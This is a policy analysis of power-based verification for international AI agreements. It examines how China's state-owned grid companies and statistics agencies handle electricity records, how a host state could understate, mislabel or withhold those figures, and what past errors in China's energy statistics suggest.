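# State Control of Electricity Data as a Limit on Verifying AI Agreements

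## Electricity as evidence of AI computing, and why the utility's records matter

Power-based verification is a proposed way of checking claims about artificial intelligence (AI). A government or an international body would measure or estimate how much electricity another country's data centres use, and infer how much AI computing they do. The idea comes from a wider literature on international agreements to limit the training or use of the most capable AI systems. So far these agreements are only drafts and proposals, and their drafters mostly assume that states will not accept limits unless they can check that rivals comply. Power-based verification relies on electricity because AI computing requires it. Anyone can copy a program in seconds, but the chips that train a large model sit in a building that may need as much power as a city.

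The verifier is the party that checks compliance with the agreement, and the host state is the government whose territory it checks. An undeclared site is a data centre that the host state had to report under the agreement but did not. In many countries, the host state owns the grid company, which both reads customers' meters and supplies the official figures. A verifier that looks for undeclared sites by asking such a company, called a state-integrated utility, for its power records is in effect asking the government it is checking.

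### How much power AI computing takes

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. Engineers measure a large site's power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), where 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Statisticians measure a country's energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh). A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year. A verifier can roughly estimate a site's power from a satellite photograph or a building permit, but statistical yearbooks report energy, and converting between the two requires some knowledge of how close to full power the site runs on average.

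Most of the literature counts AI hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The server around the chip also draws power, so the total per chip is higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) each. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, or 1 kW each. Both papers cite Nvidia's data sheet for the same server, so the difference is probably rounding, but it shows roughly how precise these conversions are.

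The load is also unusually steady. AI hardware is scarce and costs far more than the electricity it uses, so the Institute for Progress, a think tank, concludes that AI data centres must run around the clock. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than by night. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a high, flat load as the pattern to look for in utility records.

Electricity demand at AI data centres is only roughly flat. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues the largest AI data centres from satellite imagery and permits, finds that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who assumed full power all year would overstate a site's energy use by between a quarter and two thirds.

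In late November 2026 the largest site in that catalogue by power was Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, at 1,037 MW. That figure covers only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50%. Combining the ranges suggests that New Carlisle would use roughly 6.5 to 11 TWh a year. Even though the site's owner and location are publicly known, the gap between the low and high estimates equals a steady load of half a gigawatt.

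Estimating computing capacity from power use adds further uncertainty. Colossus 2 in Memphis is the second-largest site by power, at 946 MW, but it has far more computing capacity than New Carlisle, Indiana (1.11 million H100-equivalents against 818,000), and about 50% more per megawatt. Chips also become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite a gain in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a fixed amount of computing would need about a tenth of the power after five years. A verifier whose detection threshold stayed at 10 MW would therefore miss increasing amounts of computing.

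### What the proposals expect from power data

Wasil, Reed and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They thought electricity could help detect both unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. The method is to measure the energy that reaches a data centre, use it to estimate how many calculations the chips performed, and compare that estimate with what the agreement allows. They expected coarse measurements to catch only large violations. They also acknowledged that the method is "unproven in practice" and that detailed consumption data will probably be hard to get.

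Economists have compared China's reported economic growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth figures were too high. This is a slightly awkward precedent for using electricity records to verify an AI agreement, because the comparison works only if the energy figures are more trustworthy than the growth figures. They may have been, at a time when nobody had much reason to falsify them. Once electricity figures become evidence of compliance with a treaty, the host state has a reason to falsify them.

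Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, five of which include power monitoring as a way to find hidden sites. The five put very different weight on it. Scher and colleagues are the most hopeful. They argue that electricity data is "generally less sensitive than other intelligence sources", so states would share it more readily, and that a site with anomalously high consumption would get a visit. Visits might extend to every aluminium smelter, to check that none has become a data centre. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and give it no rating for smaller sites.

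Their draft treaty, however, would require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and 16 such chips draw perhaps 20 kW. The table lists the ratings alongside the power involved and the time a site of each size would need to reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations. These times are for chips running at their full rated speed, so real training runs would take longer.

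| H100-equivalents | Approximate steady draw | Time to reach the training limit | Rating of power monitoring in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | about 3 hours | very useful |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | very useful |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | none |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 117 days | none |

So a site that draws as much power as a large hotel or hospital could break the draft's central rule within a few weeks, and according to the draft, power data would not help find it. This is a serious gap, which other methods such as supply-chain tracking and whistleblowers have to fill.

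Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful that electricity use can reveal even fairly large sites. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think this is too little to be a useful sign. They care about sites of that size because developers are learning to train one model across several distant data centres, so the total across sites matters more than the size of any one. They advise tracking the chips themselves, since fewer than 20 factories make them, and treating the search for data centres as a supplement.

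Part of the disagreement is about what else draws 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that level worldwide, probably an undercount because it misses Chinese facilities and companies' private ones. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10 GW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and big hospital or university campuses also run day and night. A utility can easily identify a 10 MW customer, but not whether that customer is doing AI from the size of the load alone. This is less of a problem for Scher and colleagues because their inspectors could visit the sites, and about a thousand visits would be a lot of work but feasible. Without that right of access, a list of 10 MW loads identifies only sites that might be doing AI.

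### Who supplies the figures

Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of detection methods lists what a verifier would need to use each one. Satellites can be used without anyone's permission, but power monitoring requires "utility cooperation", which in their view limits its use against an unwilling state. Wasil and colleagues, however, include energy monitoring among the national technical means, the methods a state can use without the other side's consent. Both can be right, because they are referring to different data.

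Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind the meter readings, customer lists, and regional and national totals that the host state or its utility hands over. These are the most complete data anyone has, because they cover every customer on the grid, including those no verifier suspects, though a load with its own power supply may never appear in them. They are only as reliable as the party that provides them. Within one country this is a minor concern, since a regulator can usually compel a private utility to disclose its records and the utility has little to gain from protecting a customer. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. That omission is the central problem when the utility is integrated with the state, because "utility cooperation" then means the cooperation of the host state.

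Wasil and colleagues start from the opposite case, in which the verifier obtains grid data by espionage. The records a grid company keeps for its own billing and operations have one advantage over published tables because the company needs them to be accurate. But access through espionage is patchy and can end suddenly, and the verifier may be unable to use what it learns. Wasil and colleagues point out that the source of intelligence is often classified, which makes the intelligence a poor basis for argument in an international forum. A government may therefore believe it has found an undeclared site but have no evidence it can show to other parties.

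The verifier's remaining option is to take its own measurements. With the host state's consent, it could install instruments at a declared site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, mentions that engineers could add tamper-detecting power meters to existing hardware. Without consent, the verifier would have to observe from outside, chiefly by satellite. Neither kind of measurement depends on the host state's honesty, but both have limited coverage. A meter measures one connection, and a satellite image is most informative when someone already has a reason to study that spot.

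In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish unilateral from cooperative checking. They expect unilateral means to show the broad shape of another state's activities, including its investments in power infrastructure. That seems about the most a verifier can learn about electricity without help. The verifier could notice that a country is building many gigawatts of new supply, but not determine which customers use it.

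### Two questions a verifier may ask

How much electricity data matters depends on what the verifier wants to know. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks, accounting for all use of the data centres the verifier knows about and establishing that nobody has hidden ones. For electricity, the questions are whether a declared site's consumption matches its declaration and whether undeclared sites exist.

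At a declared site, the verifier knows which building to inspect and roughly what equipment should be inside. Under an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, it may also measure power use on site. In one version of this, which Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, the verifier calculates how much power the declared chips should draw, compares that with what the site does draw, and treats an excess as a sign of undeclared chips. This is harder where a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary servers, because the expected figure is less precise. A power reading also reveals little about what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart think classifying workloads by power use would probably be difficult if a state were trying to mislead the verifier. But these are engineering problems at a known site, and national electricity statistics have little bearing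 on them.

A host state that wants to show it has no undeclared sites must prove a negative about its entire territory. Harack and colleagues observe that verifying a claim of the form "no X is occurring" often takes an exhaustive search for all the ways in which X could be occurring. For electricity, that would mean accounting for every large load in the country, and only the utility has a list of those. Baker and colleagues give power meters a substantial role inside declared data centres but do not propose power monitoring as a way of finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the sites that matter get smaller, detecting hidden capacity is the first part of verification to fail.

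A verifier with good instruments might therefore be confident that all the declared data centres are complying with the agreement, yet have almost no idea whether there are others. The reverse seems less likely but is possible. A small country with open power records and no room for a large unexplained load might convince everyone that it has no big undeclared site, while refusing to let foreigners put meters inside the declared ones.

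### Three things a host state can do to the data

A host state that controls the records can spoil them as evidence in three ways, and each leaves the verifier with a different problem.

A state can publish a figure for national or regional electricity consumption that is lower than the true one. To keep the accounts balanced, it must also lower its figures for generation or imports, or raise its figure for losses. If it doesn't, the gap is easier to notice when the hidden site is large. A site drawing a steady 1 GW leaves 8.76 TWh a year to explain, while one drawing 10 MW leaves less than 0.09 TWh, which in a large country is probably within the ordinary error of the statistics.

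A host state can also report every total truthfully but attribute the electricity to the wrong customer or industry. Comparing totals will not reveal this, because the totals are correct. Only evidence about the particular site can contradict the false label, which is why Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to smelters whose power use already has an innocent explanation on paper. This is arguably the worst of the three acts for the verifier. It is the easiest for the host state, which has to alter only one entry and does not have to rebalance the national account, and the false label need not look strange, because many industries have steady 10 MW loads.

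The host state can also withhold the data, by not publishing it or not sharing it, which leaves the verifier no false record to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest a partial remedy from nuclear non-proliferation. The parties could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a real violation, or could make the refusal itself a violation. That works only where the agreement obliges the host state to provide the data. A government that stopped publishing its electricity statistics years before it signed any agreement broke no promise by doing so, and may have had reasons unrelated to AI. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses, from a request for clarification through focused investigation to a demand for more intrusive measures. At a declared site, the verifier can escalate fairly quickly because it knows which meter to ask for. In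 a search for undeclared sites, it may need the withheld records to know where to look.

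## How electricity data pass from the meter to the state in China

The problem of state-held records matters most in China, which any serious agreement to limit AI would have to cover. Two state-integrated utilities, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all of the country's electricity network.

A data centre in Ningxia, in north-west China, that draws a steady 10 MW would use 87.6 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Each kilowatt-hour is recorded several times as the data pass from the meter to Beijing. Someone could alter any one of these records, but it would then no longer match the others. How much that helps a verifier depends on who holds the other records.

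### The two grid companies

State Grid supplies more than 1.1 billion people. An official list of grid companies names 27 of its subsidiaries, from Shanghai to Xinjiang and Tibet. Southern Grid supplies the southern provinces of Guangdong, Guangxi, Yunnan, Guizhou and Hainan. The list also names 15 local companies. The important one for AI is Inner Mongolia Power, because large data-centre clusters are in its territory, around Hohhot and Ulanqab. A verifier that had arrangements with both national companies would still need another with Inner Mongolia Power to cover those clusters.

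The Communist Party leadership chooses the chairmen of State Grid and Southern Grid, who also head the companies' Party committees. State Grid opens its *Social Responsibility Report* for 2025 by promising to serve the work of the Party and the state. Article 3 of the 2024 Energy Law requires all energy work to uphold Party leadership and follow the official outlook on national security. Talbert (2026) writes in *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs* that the state can requisition the capabilities of state-owned companies for security and military purposes. None of this is evidence that the grid companies falsify anything, but they would have no obvious grounds to refuse if the government ordered them to.

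### From the meter to the bill

The current rules for supplying electricity to customers are in Decree 14 of 2024, issued by China's planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The supply company buys, installs, seals, tests, moves and replaces the billing meter, and the customer gives the company access to it. Customers may install their own meters inside their sites, but those readings do not count for billing. The company reads the billing meter on fixed dates and may do so remotely.

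State Grid also tests the meters before they go into use. Under an official authorisation, its metrology centre in Ningxia checked more than 260,000 meters and current transformers in 2025 and passed 99.89% of them, as ChinaNews reported in *Safeguarding Livelihoods Through Strict Metering Oversight* (2026). So at the first step, the same company approves the meters, owns the readings and stores them.

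Under the decree, a customer who doubts a meter can demand a test within five working days, and can then take the dispute to a qualified outside laboratory. These safeguards work because the customer wants a low reading and the company wants a correct one. At an undeclared site that the state wanted to keep secret, neither the customer nor the company would have a reason to complain.

A false meter reading would conflict with other records the grid company holds. Before it connects a large customer, the company collects an application, draws up a supply plan and inspects the finished installation. It may then charge partly by the size of the customer's transformers or by peak demand, and large customers usually pay in at least three instalments a month. Grid companies also compare the electricity they send down a line with the amount they bill for, chiefly to catch theft, so their own engineers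 would probably notice missing electricity before any statistician did. A few local staff could change one entry, but keeping all the records consistent would involve people in metering, billing, engineering and line management, all of whom work for the same company.

Since the market reforms, other organisations have also held copies of the data. A customer in the power market buys from a generator or a retailer, which needs to know how much electricity the customer used. Huanqiu, a news site, reports that market trades covered 6.6 trillion kWh in 2025, or 64% of national consumption, and that the market had over a million registered participants and more than 5,000 retailers. Shanghai's 2026 plan for direct electricity trading aims to bring business customers connected at 10 kilovolts and above into the market, each under its company registration number. China Policy's *National power market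 completes foundational 1+6 regulatory framework* summarises rules announced in August 2025, under which trading centres provide settlement services and grid companies handle the payments.

The trading centre and the customer's supplier also hold the figures, which makes it harder for a local manager to falsify a reading unnoticed, because the records would no longer match. But both get their figures from the grid company's meter, so if the meter reading is false from the start, every copy will contain the same error.

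### From the bill to the national total

Three organisations handle most of China's official electricity figures. The National Energy Administration (NEA), which comes under the NDRC, regulates the industry. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) compiles the national energy accounts. The China Electricity Council (CEC), the power companies' association, publishes figures and supplies them to the NBS.

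The table lists the main filings, drawn from the NBS's *Energy Statistics Reporting System* (2024), the NEA's *Energy Industry Monitoring and Statistical Survey System* (2018) and the *Regulations on Information Reporting by Power Companies*, in force since April 2024. The daily filing comes from the 2018 system, which was approved only until July 2021, but the 2024 regulations also set a deadline of noon the next day for daily reports.

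| Who files | What they report | Who receives it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Grid and Southern Grid | Generation, electricity received from other grids, peak load and coal stocks, for each provincial grid | NEA | Daily |
| State Grid | Generation, for the country and by regional grid | NBS | Every five days |
| Local power suppliers | Electricity use by all organisations and households | Provincial statistics bureau, then NBS | Monthly |
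| CEC | Flows between provinces, and monitoring data on all power producers | NBS | Monthly |
| Large companies outside industry | Their own electricity use and what they paid for it | NBS, through provincial bureaux | Quarterly |
| Power generators | Fuel bought, burned and in stock | NEA offices and provincial authorities | On a schedule the NEA sets |

Data on electricity use in Ningxia therefore reach Beijing by at least two routes. The monthly figure starts with data from customers and passes through the provincial statistics bureau, while the daily figure starts with data from power plants and transmission lines. The NEA calls one of its daily quantities "electricity use", but defines it as the generation that the grid's dispatchers control plus whatever the grid receives from its neighbours, so it doesn't include readings from customers' meters. If somebody only reduced the data centre's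 meter reading, the hidden load would be missing from the monthly figure but still counted in the daily one.

In principle this is a good check, but only for large amounts of electricity. National consumption in 2024 was 9.85 trillion kWh. The Ningxia site would account for less than one part in 100,000 of that, and a 1 GW site for only 0.09%. The comparison is more likely to work within one province or on one line, but only the grid company can make it at that level.

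The quarterly filing from large companies may be more useful to a verifier because it covers named users. It applies to service companies and other non-industrial firms, above certain size limits, that use energy equivalent to at least 10,000 tonnes of standard coal a year. At the NBS's conversion rate of 0.1229 kg of coal per kWh, that is 81 million kWh, or a steady load of about 9.3 MW. This happens to be close to the 10 MW at which power monitoring may become useful in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Each firm must enter its own electricity use online, in kilowatt-hours, along with the cost in yuan, so an official with access to the grid company's bill could compare it with the filing.

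China therefore already collects something close to a register of large electricity users outside industry, with their consumption. Its use as a register of data centres is limited because each company files a single total, even if it has ten sites. The energy balance, the table in which supply must match use, also covers all energy activity "except the military system", so a verifier could learn nothing from it about data centres run by the military, even if every line were correct.

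How hard these figures are to falsify depends on the level at which someone does it. A provincial official who understated the province's consumption would contradict State Grid's generation figures and the CEC's record of flows between provinces, neither of which passes through the provincial bureau. In a summary of its energy surveys, the NBS describes a similar arrangement for the energy balance, which each province compiles and the NBS then reviews. These parallel filings give the central government some protection against misreporting by provinces and companies.

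If the central government wanted a lower total, it would need only a few people to change the published number. Many more people would be able to see that the number was wrong, because the NEA, the CEC, State Grid and the provincial bureaux would still have figures that contradicted it. To make those figures match, the government would have to instruct people in every one of these bodies, which would raise the chance of a leak. A foreign verifier cannot see any of the conflicting records, so a leak is probably the most it could hope for from the internal checks.

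### The law on false figures and on secrecy

Everyone who files energy data must by law file it truthfully. Beijing's statistics bureau reprints the penalties from the Statistics Law in its *Energy and Water Statistics Reporting System* (2026). A company that supplies false or incomplete data risks a warning and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 yuan (roughly 70,000 US dollars) in serious cases, and any public officials responsible face disciplinary action. The 2024 reporting regulations for power companies require a responsible manager to approve each filing and the head of the company to sign the important ones.

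These rules deter companies from deceiving the state. But the statistics offices and the NEA enforce them, so the rules do not protect a foreign verifier if the state itself wants a false figure.

The law treats disclosure more severely than false reporting. The Data Security Law of 2021 protects "important data", which ministries and regions list in catalogues, and "core data", which bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's essential livelihood or major public interests. A company that breaks the rules on core data and harms national interests can be fined up to 10 million yuan, twenty times the maximum for false statistics, and may also face prosecution. Whether one customer's meter readings fall into either class depends on the catalogues, but a complete set of load data for a provincial grid probably would.

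China also restricts sending data abroad. Operators of critical infrastructure, including energy networks, must keep important data inside China unless they pass a government security assessment. Under the Data Security Law, nobody may give data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency without official approval. The Statistics Law requires statisticians to protect state secrets, "work secrets" and commercial secrets they come across. The *Regulations on the Security Protection of Power Monitoring Systems* (2024) require grid control systems to run on dedicated networks isolated from others, so a live feed to a foreign inspectorate would need an exception to that design.

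The Chinese government wrote these laws and could approve a transfer of data to a verifier under an agreement it had signed. If it cited the Data Security Law as a reason to refuse, that would be a political decision. The laws mainly constrain people who might otherwise help a verifier informally, such as an engineer at a grid company or an analyst at a Chinese university. A whistleblower who passed on load data would take a far greater risk than a manager who signed a false return.

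### What a foreign researcher can get

Ember's *China Methodology* (2026) describes how the energy think tank assembles its data on Chinese power generation, and so gives a good idea of what an outsider can obtain. It concludes that no single public source is complete.

The National Bureau of Statistics publishes monthly national generation from thermal, hydro, nuclear, wind and solar plants. These figures cover only companies with revenue above 20 million yuan, combine coal and gas in a single thermal total, and include no separate figure for January. Ember corrects them with quarterly data from the National Energy Administration and more complete annual sources. The China Electricity Council's report on the power industry in 2024 gives total national consumption, its 6.8% growth over the year, and growth for sectors as specific as livestock farming.

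Provincial data are sparser. Ember produces monthly figures for generation by fuel in 31 provinces, but it models some of them itself, especially those for solar power. The CEC publishes provincial generation by fuel once a year. Its thermal figures are consistently lower than those in the NBS's annual statistics, so a discrepancy between the two is normal.

None of these sources includes data below the provincial level, such as figures for a city, a substation or a customer. A few researchers get data that the public does not. Carbon Monitor, an academic project, uses such data from the CEC to make daily estimates of Chinese generation, and Ember uses those estimates to separate coal power from gas power. This access depends on a relationship that the Chinese side can end.

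Outsiders have only estimates of how much electricity China's data centres use in total. *Power Surge* (2025), by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, puts their consumption at 166 TWh in 2024, or 1.7% of the national total. That is an average load of about 19 GW. The projections it gives for 2030 range from 300 to 600 TWh. The difference is equivalent to a constant load of 34 GW, or more than 3,000 sites like the one in Ningxia. The total is too uncertain for a verifier to subtract the declared data centres and treat the remainder as evidence of undeclared ones.

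### What the owner of the records can see

China has already searched its own territory for undeclared computing. In May 2021 the central government called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining, and in September the NDRC and other departments ordered local governments to find and close the remaining mines. A mine draws a large, steady amount of power, much as an AI data centre does, so electricity records were an obvious place to look. Officials also used other evidence. In Jiangsu province, for example, the communications regulator looked for mining traffic on the internet.

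The results were mixed. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where miners are from the internet addresses they use to connect to shared mining pools. It found that China's share of bitcoin mining fell to about zero in July and August 2021 but was back at 22% in September. Bitcoin mining used about 100 TWh a year worldwide at the time, so a 22% share would mean that more than 2 GW of load was still running in China after the ban. Both shares are uncertain because miners can disguise their addresses, and the sudden return suggests that many of them had never stopped.

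The mining case suggests that complete records are not enough by themselves, since somebody has to check each suspicious load on site. It doesn't quite show that even the owner of the records cannot find hidden computing, because mines were often small and easy to move, and some local officials may have had little wish to find them. A data centre that trains large models is bigger and stays where it is. However, the operator of an undeclared data centre might have the state's help, whereas the miners were hiding from the state. A foreign verifier would also start with much worse data and have no power to send the local police.

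The state probably knows more about the country's computing now than it did then. Under a programme that began in 2022, the government steers large data centres towards eight national hubs, one of them in Ningxia. In September 2025 the NDRC and the NEA issued a plan for AI in the energy sector, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has translated. Most of the plan covers how energy companies should use AI, and one listed use is software to diagnose abnormal consumption by individual customers. A verifier looking for undeclared sites would want to run roughly the same software. The plan also calls on officials to keep monitoring the energy sector's demand for computing, to plan computing, power and communication networks together, and to raise the share of green electricity that computing centres use.

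Targets like the last one require somebody to count computing centres' electricity separately from other loads. Joint planning requires more information, because planners need to know a data centre's location and expected load before it opens so that they can reserve lines and power plants for it. Those plans could be more useful to a verifier than the meter readings, because a planning file for a computing centre, unlike a billing entry, records the building's purpose. The government could leave a secret site out of the ordinary files, but it would still have to tell the substation's planners to expect a large new load.

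## What the record of China's energy statistics shows about false figures

China's energy statistics have often been wrong, and outsiders have argued about them since the late 1990s. For a verifier, the cause of an error matters more than its size. Some official figures disagree because two agencies count different things. Others were wrong because local officials misled Beijing. The central government has also been accused of publishing totals it knows to be false. This accusation would matter most under an AI agreement, but it has the weakest evidence, most of which concerns economic growth rather than electricity.

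### Agencies that count different things

In May 2024 China appeared to use more electricity than it generated. The NBS reported generation of 718 TWh and the NEA reported consumption of 775 TWh. Generation has to be larger, because power plants and transmission lines lose some electricity on the way to customers. A verifier who saw this gap without any background might well suspect tampering.

Myllyvirta (2024), in *China's clean energy pushes coal to record-low 53% share of power*, found a more ordinary explanation in how the NBS compiles its monthly figures. The NBS adjusts them to a 30-day month, but May has 31 days. Its monthly survey also leaves out small producers, including solar panels on homes and factories, so it misses about half of the country's solar output. Myllyvirta replaced the bureau's wind and solar figures with his own estimates, multiplying installed capacity by its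 capacity factor for the month. For solar, 691 GW at 19% of full output over 720 hours comes to about 94 TWh.

| May 2024 | Generation (TWh) | Consumption (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 718 | 775 |
| Both on a 30-day basis | 718 | 750 |
| With wind and solar estimated from capacity | 783 | 750 |

The remaining 33 TWh is 4.2% of generation, close to the average transmission loss of 4.5% in 2023, so the accounts roughly balance. But Myllyvirta's inputs also came from Chinese official bodies and the CEC, so his calculation shows that the official figures are consistent with each other, not that they are true. Nobody publishes monthly losses, and the difference between a 4.2% loss and a 4.5% loss is equivalent to about 3 GW of constant load.

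There was also a false alarm that month, when the NEA left out its usual figures on how fully wind and solar plants were running. The omission looked like concealment, and press reports speculated that the numbers must be bad. The CEC's data later showed that solar plants had run at a higher rate than a year before, and that the rate for wind had fallen by no more than it often does.

Leaving out small plants distorts growth rates as well as totals. The NBS put growth in generation at 6.4% for the first half of 2024, while Ember, using NEA data on small plants, calculated 7.3%, according to Reuters' *China's monthly reports understate power output as renewables surge* (2024). The published growth rates also do not match the published totals because, as Ember explains, more companies enter the survey each year and the bureau calculates growth on the fuller sample without first correcting the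 old totals. An analyst who divides this year's figure by last year's will therefore get a different growth rate from the official one, even though nobody has falsified the data.

The problem has continued since it was publicized. Andaman Partners' *China's Power Generation Expands as Renewables Gain Share* (2026) gives solar growth of 24.4% for 2025, probably from the NBS survey. Myllyvirta's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* gives 43%. For May 2026, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air still estimated wind and solar output from capacity and weather, and took only thermal, nuclear and hydropower output from the NBS, according to the notes to its *China Energy and Emissions Trends* (2026).

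Changing a definition can also shift reported electricity use between industries without changing the total. In July 2018 the NEA announced that farming had used 6.5 TWh in June, 6.6% more than in June 2017. But a year earlier it had put the June 2017 figure at 12 TWh, and by that figure farming's use had fallen by about 46%. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's official figures*, the agency explained that it had stopped counting some support services as agriculture. Chinese economists complained that it had given no warning. The redefinition removed about 5.9 TWh a month from the farming figure, equivalent to a steady 8 GW, and outsiders learned of it only because someone compared two press releases. The reclassification appears to have been honest, but a dishonest one would have looked much the same from abroad.

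A verifier could be misled in a similar way by the category most relevant to its work. The NEA reports electricity use by "internet data services", which Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026) puts at 49.4 TWh for the first half of 2026, up 44% on the year before. A CEC official told Xinhua that this was close to the total for all of 2024. But the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put the consumption of China's data centres in 2024 at 166 TWh, more than three times as much. The difference is equivalent to a constant load of about 13 GW.

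The most likely reason is again a difference in definitions. The official category probably covers companies whose main business is selling data services, so a bank's or a carmaker's own data centre would be counted under banking or car manufacturing. The American estimate may also be too high. Either way, a verifier who took the official figure to cover all data centres would start by looking for 13 GW that isn't actually missing.

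### Coal from mines that had officially closed

Local misreporting has produced larger errors. The best-documented case began in the late 1990s, when official figures showed China's economy growing strongly while its energy use fell. *Accuracy and Reliability of China's Energy Statistics* (Sinton, 2001) reports that output of primary energy (fuels and power as first produced, which in China was mostly coal) fell by 18% between 1996 and 1999, from 1,326 to 1,091 million tonnes of coal equivalent. Reported energy use fell by only 6%.

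Sinton checked these figures against each other. Officially, China burned 195 million tonnes more coal than it mined in 1999 and 175 million tonnes more in 2000, and it was also a net exporter. Stockpiles could cover roughly the amount exported. That left 370 million tonnes, about 15% of all the coal used over the two years, with no apparent source.

The unreported coal probably came from small mines that were officially closed. The government reported that its campaign against small mines had shut 46,000 of 74,000 by the end of 2000, but many reopened. Sinton calculated that if half of the closed mines were working again, each producing a typical 8,000 tonnes a year, they would supply 183 million tonnes, about the size of the annual gap. He called the calculation hypothetical, but later estimates were broadly consistent with it. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Botched Coal Statistics* cites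 two Chinese researchers who put unreported production at 52 million tonnes in 1998 and 260 million in 2000. Local governments wanted the tax revenue from the mines, so they let the mines operate and left the coal out of their reported figures.

This is the closest case in the record to an undeclared data centre. The authorities had banned an activity, but it continued at officially idle sites, and local officials who profited from it kept it out of the figures. It came to light because the mines and the coal's users reported separately, and the officials who hid the production left at least some of the coal in the consumption statistics. This check is weaker for electricity in China, because the grid companies supply much of the data on both generation and use.

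The central government was poorly placed to catch the error. Sinton found that fewer than half a dozen people at the National Bureau of Statistics compiled the national energy statistics. The US Energy Information Administration had 375 people, though it also does other work. The bureau relied on provincial branches, which relied on local ones. In 1993, several provinces reportedly submitted no energy balance.

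International databases did not provide an independent check, because, as Sinton notes, the International Energy Agency, the EIA and the oil company BP all started from the NBS's figures. *Verification of energy consumption in China*, by Akimoto, Ohara and other Japanese researchers, later compared three sets of coal statistics for 1996 to 2003 with satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that burning fuel produces. The province-by-province figures just about fitted the satellite data, while the national total and the International Energy Agency's figures were too low by more than the margin of error. The satellite data showed which official figures to prefer, but the discrepancy covered a whole region's coal burning, a far larger target than any data centre.

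The electricity figures remained plausible throughout, with reported electricity use rising in step with industrial output while reported energy use fell. Sinton had the impression that electricity use was well known and coal use was not, and he expected fewer errors where the state had more control over production and distribution. Tens of thousands of small mines were hard to count, while power came from far fewer producers and went through a state-run grid. State control made the electricity statistics better for Beijing's purposes, although the same control is a problem for a foreign verifier.

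China revised its coal figures again in 2015. EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) describes new official data that raised estimates for 2000 to 2013 by up to 14% for coal consumption, in energy terms, and up to 7% for coal production. Reported consumption for 2012 rose from 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes. The statistical abstract containing the new data gave no specific reasons for the changes.

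Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* argues that poor data collection explains the revision better than the concealment some foreign coverage suggested. The NBS attributed the change to its 2013 economic census, which had covered small and medium-sized firms more fully. Many small steel mills and coal mines had never had official approval, so they were unlikely to have reported their energy use properly. The revision also raised the figure for non-fossil energy, by a larger percentage than coal, and a government trying to look clean would have had little reason to understate its hydropower and wind.

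I find no good answer to that last point if the accusation is that Beijing planned the error.

It is a weaker defence for the local officials who allowed unapproved mines and mills to run. The revision shows that the central government was willing to publish an embarrassing correction, though up to fifteen years after the coal had burned.

### When energy use became the target

Officials had little reason to adjust energy figures until Beijing began to judge them by those figures. In its plan for 2006 to 2010, Beijing set out to cut energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, by 20% from its 2005 level. Provincial leaders risked their careers if their province missed its share of the target.

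After the 2008 economic census, provinces could revise their historical statistics. In *Biased data revisions*, Ma and Zheng (2018) compared revisions in provinces under strong pressure to meet the targets with those in a control group, and found that some of the pressured provinces had raised their reported energy consumption for the base year. A higher starting point makes any later fall look larger. Checks on revisions to old data were particularly weak, so a province could improve its result without changing the current figures that people were watching.

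Other provinces actually cut consumption, though not always sensibly. According to Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice*, some leaders imposed blackouts to meet the target before the deadline.

The energy targets later supported promises to other countries. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, China pledged to cut its carbon emissions per unit of output by 40–45% from the 2005 level by 2020. A Carnegie Endowment paper contrasts such pledges, which were meant to be verifiable, with repeated doubts about the underlying data. Zheng, Shan and colleagues (2018) found in *How modifications of China's energy data affect carbon mitigation targets* that frequent revisions had made it considerably less certain whether China could meet its goals. An AI agreement that limited growth in computing power from a base year would have the same weakness unless the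 parties fixed the base-year figure when they signed.

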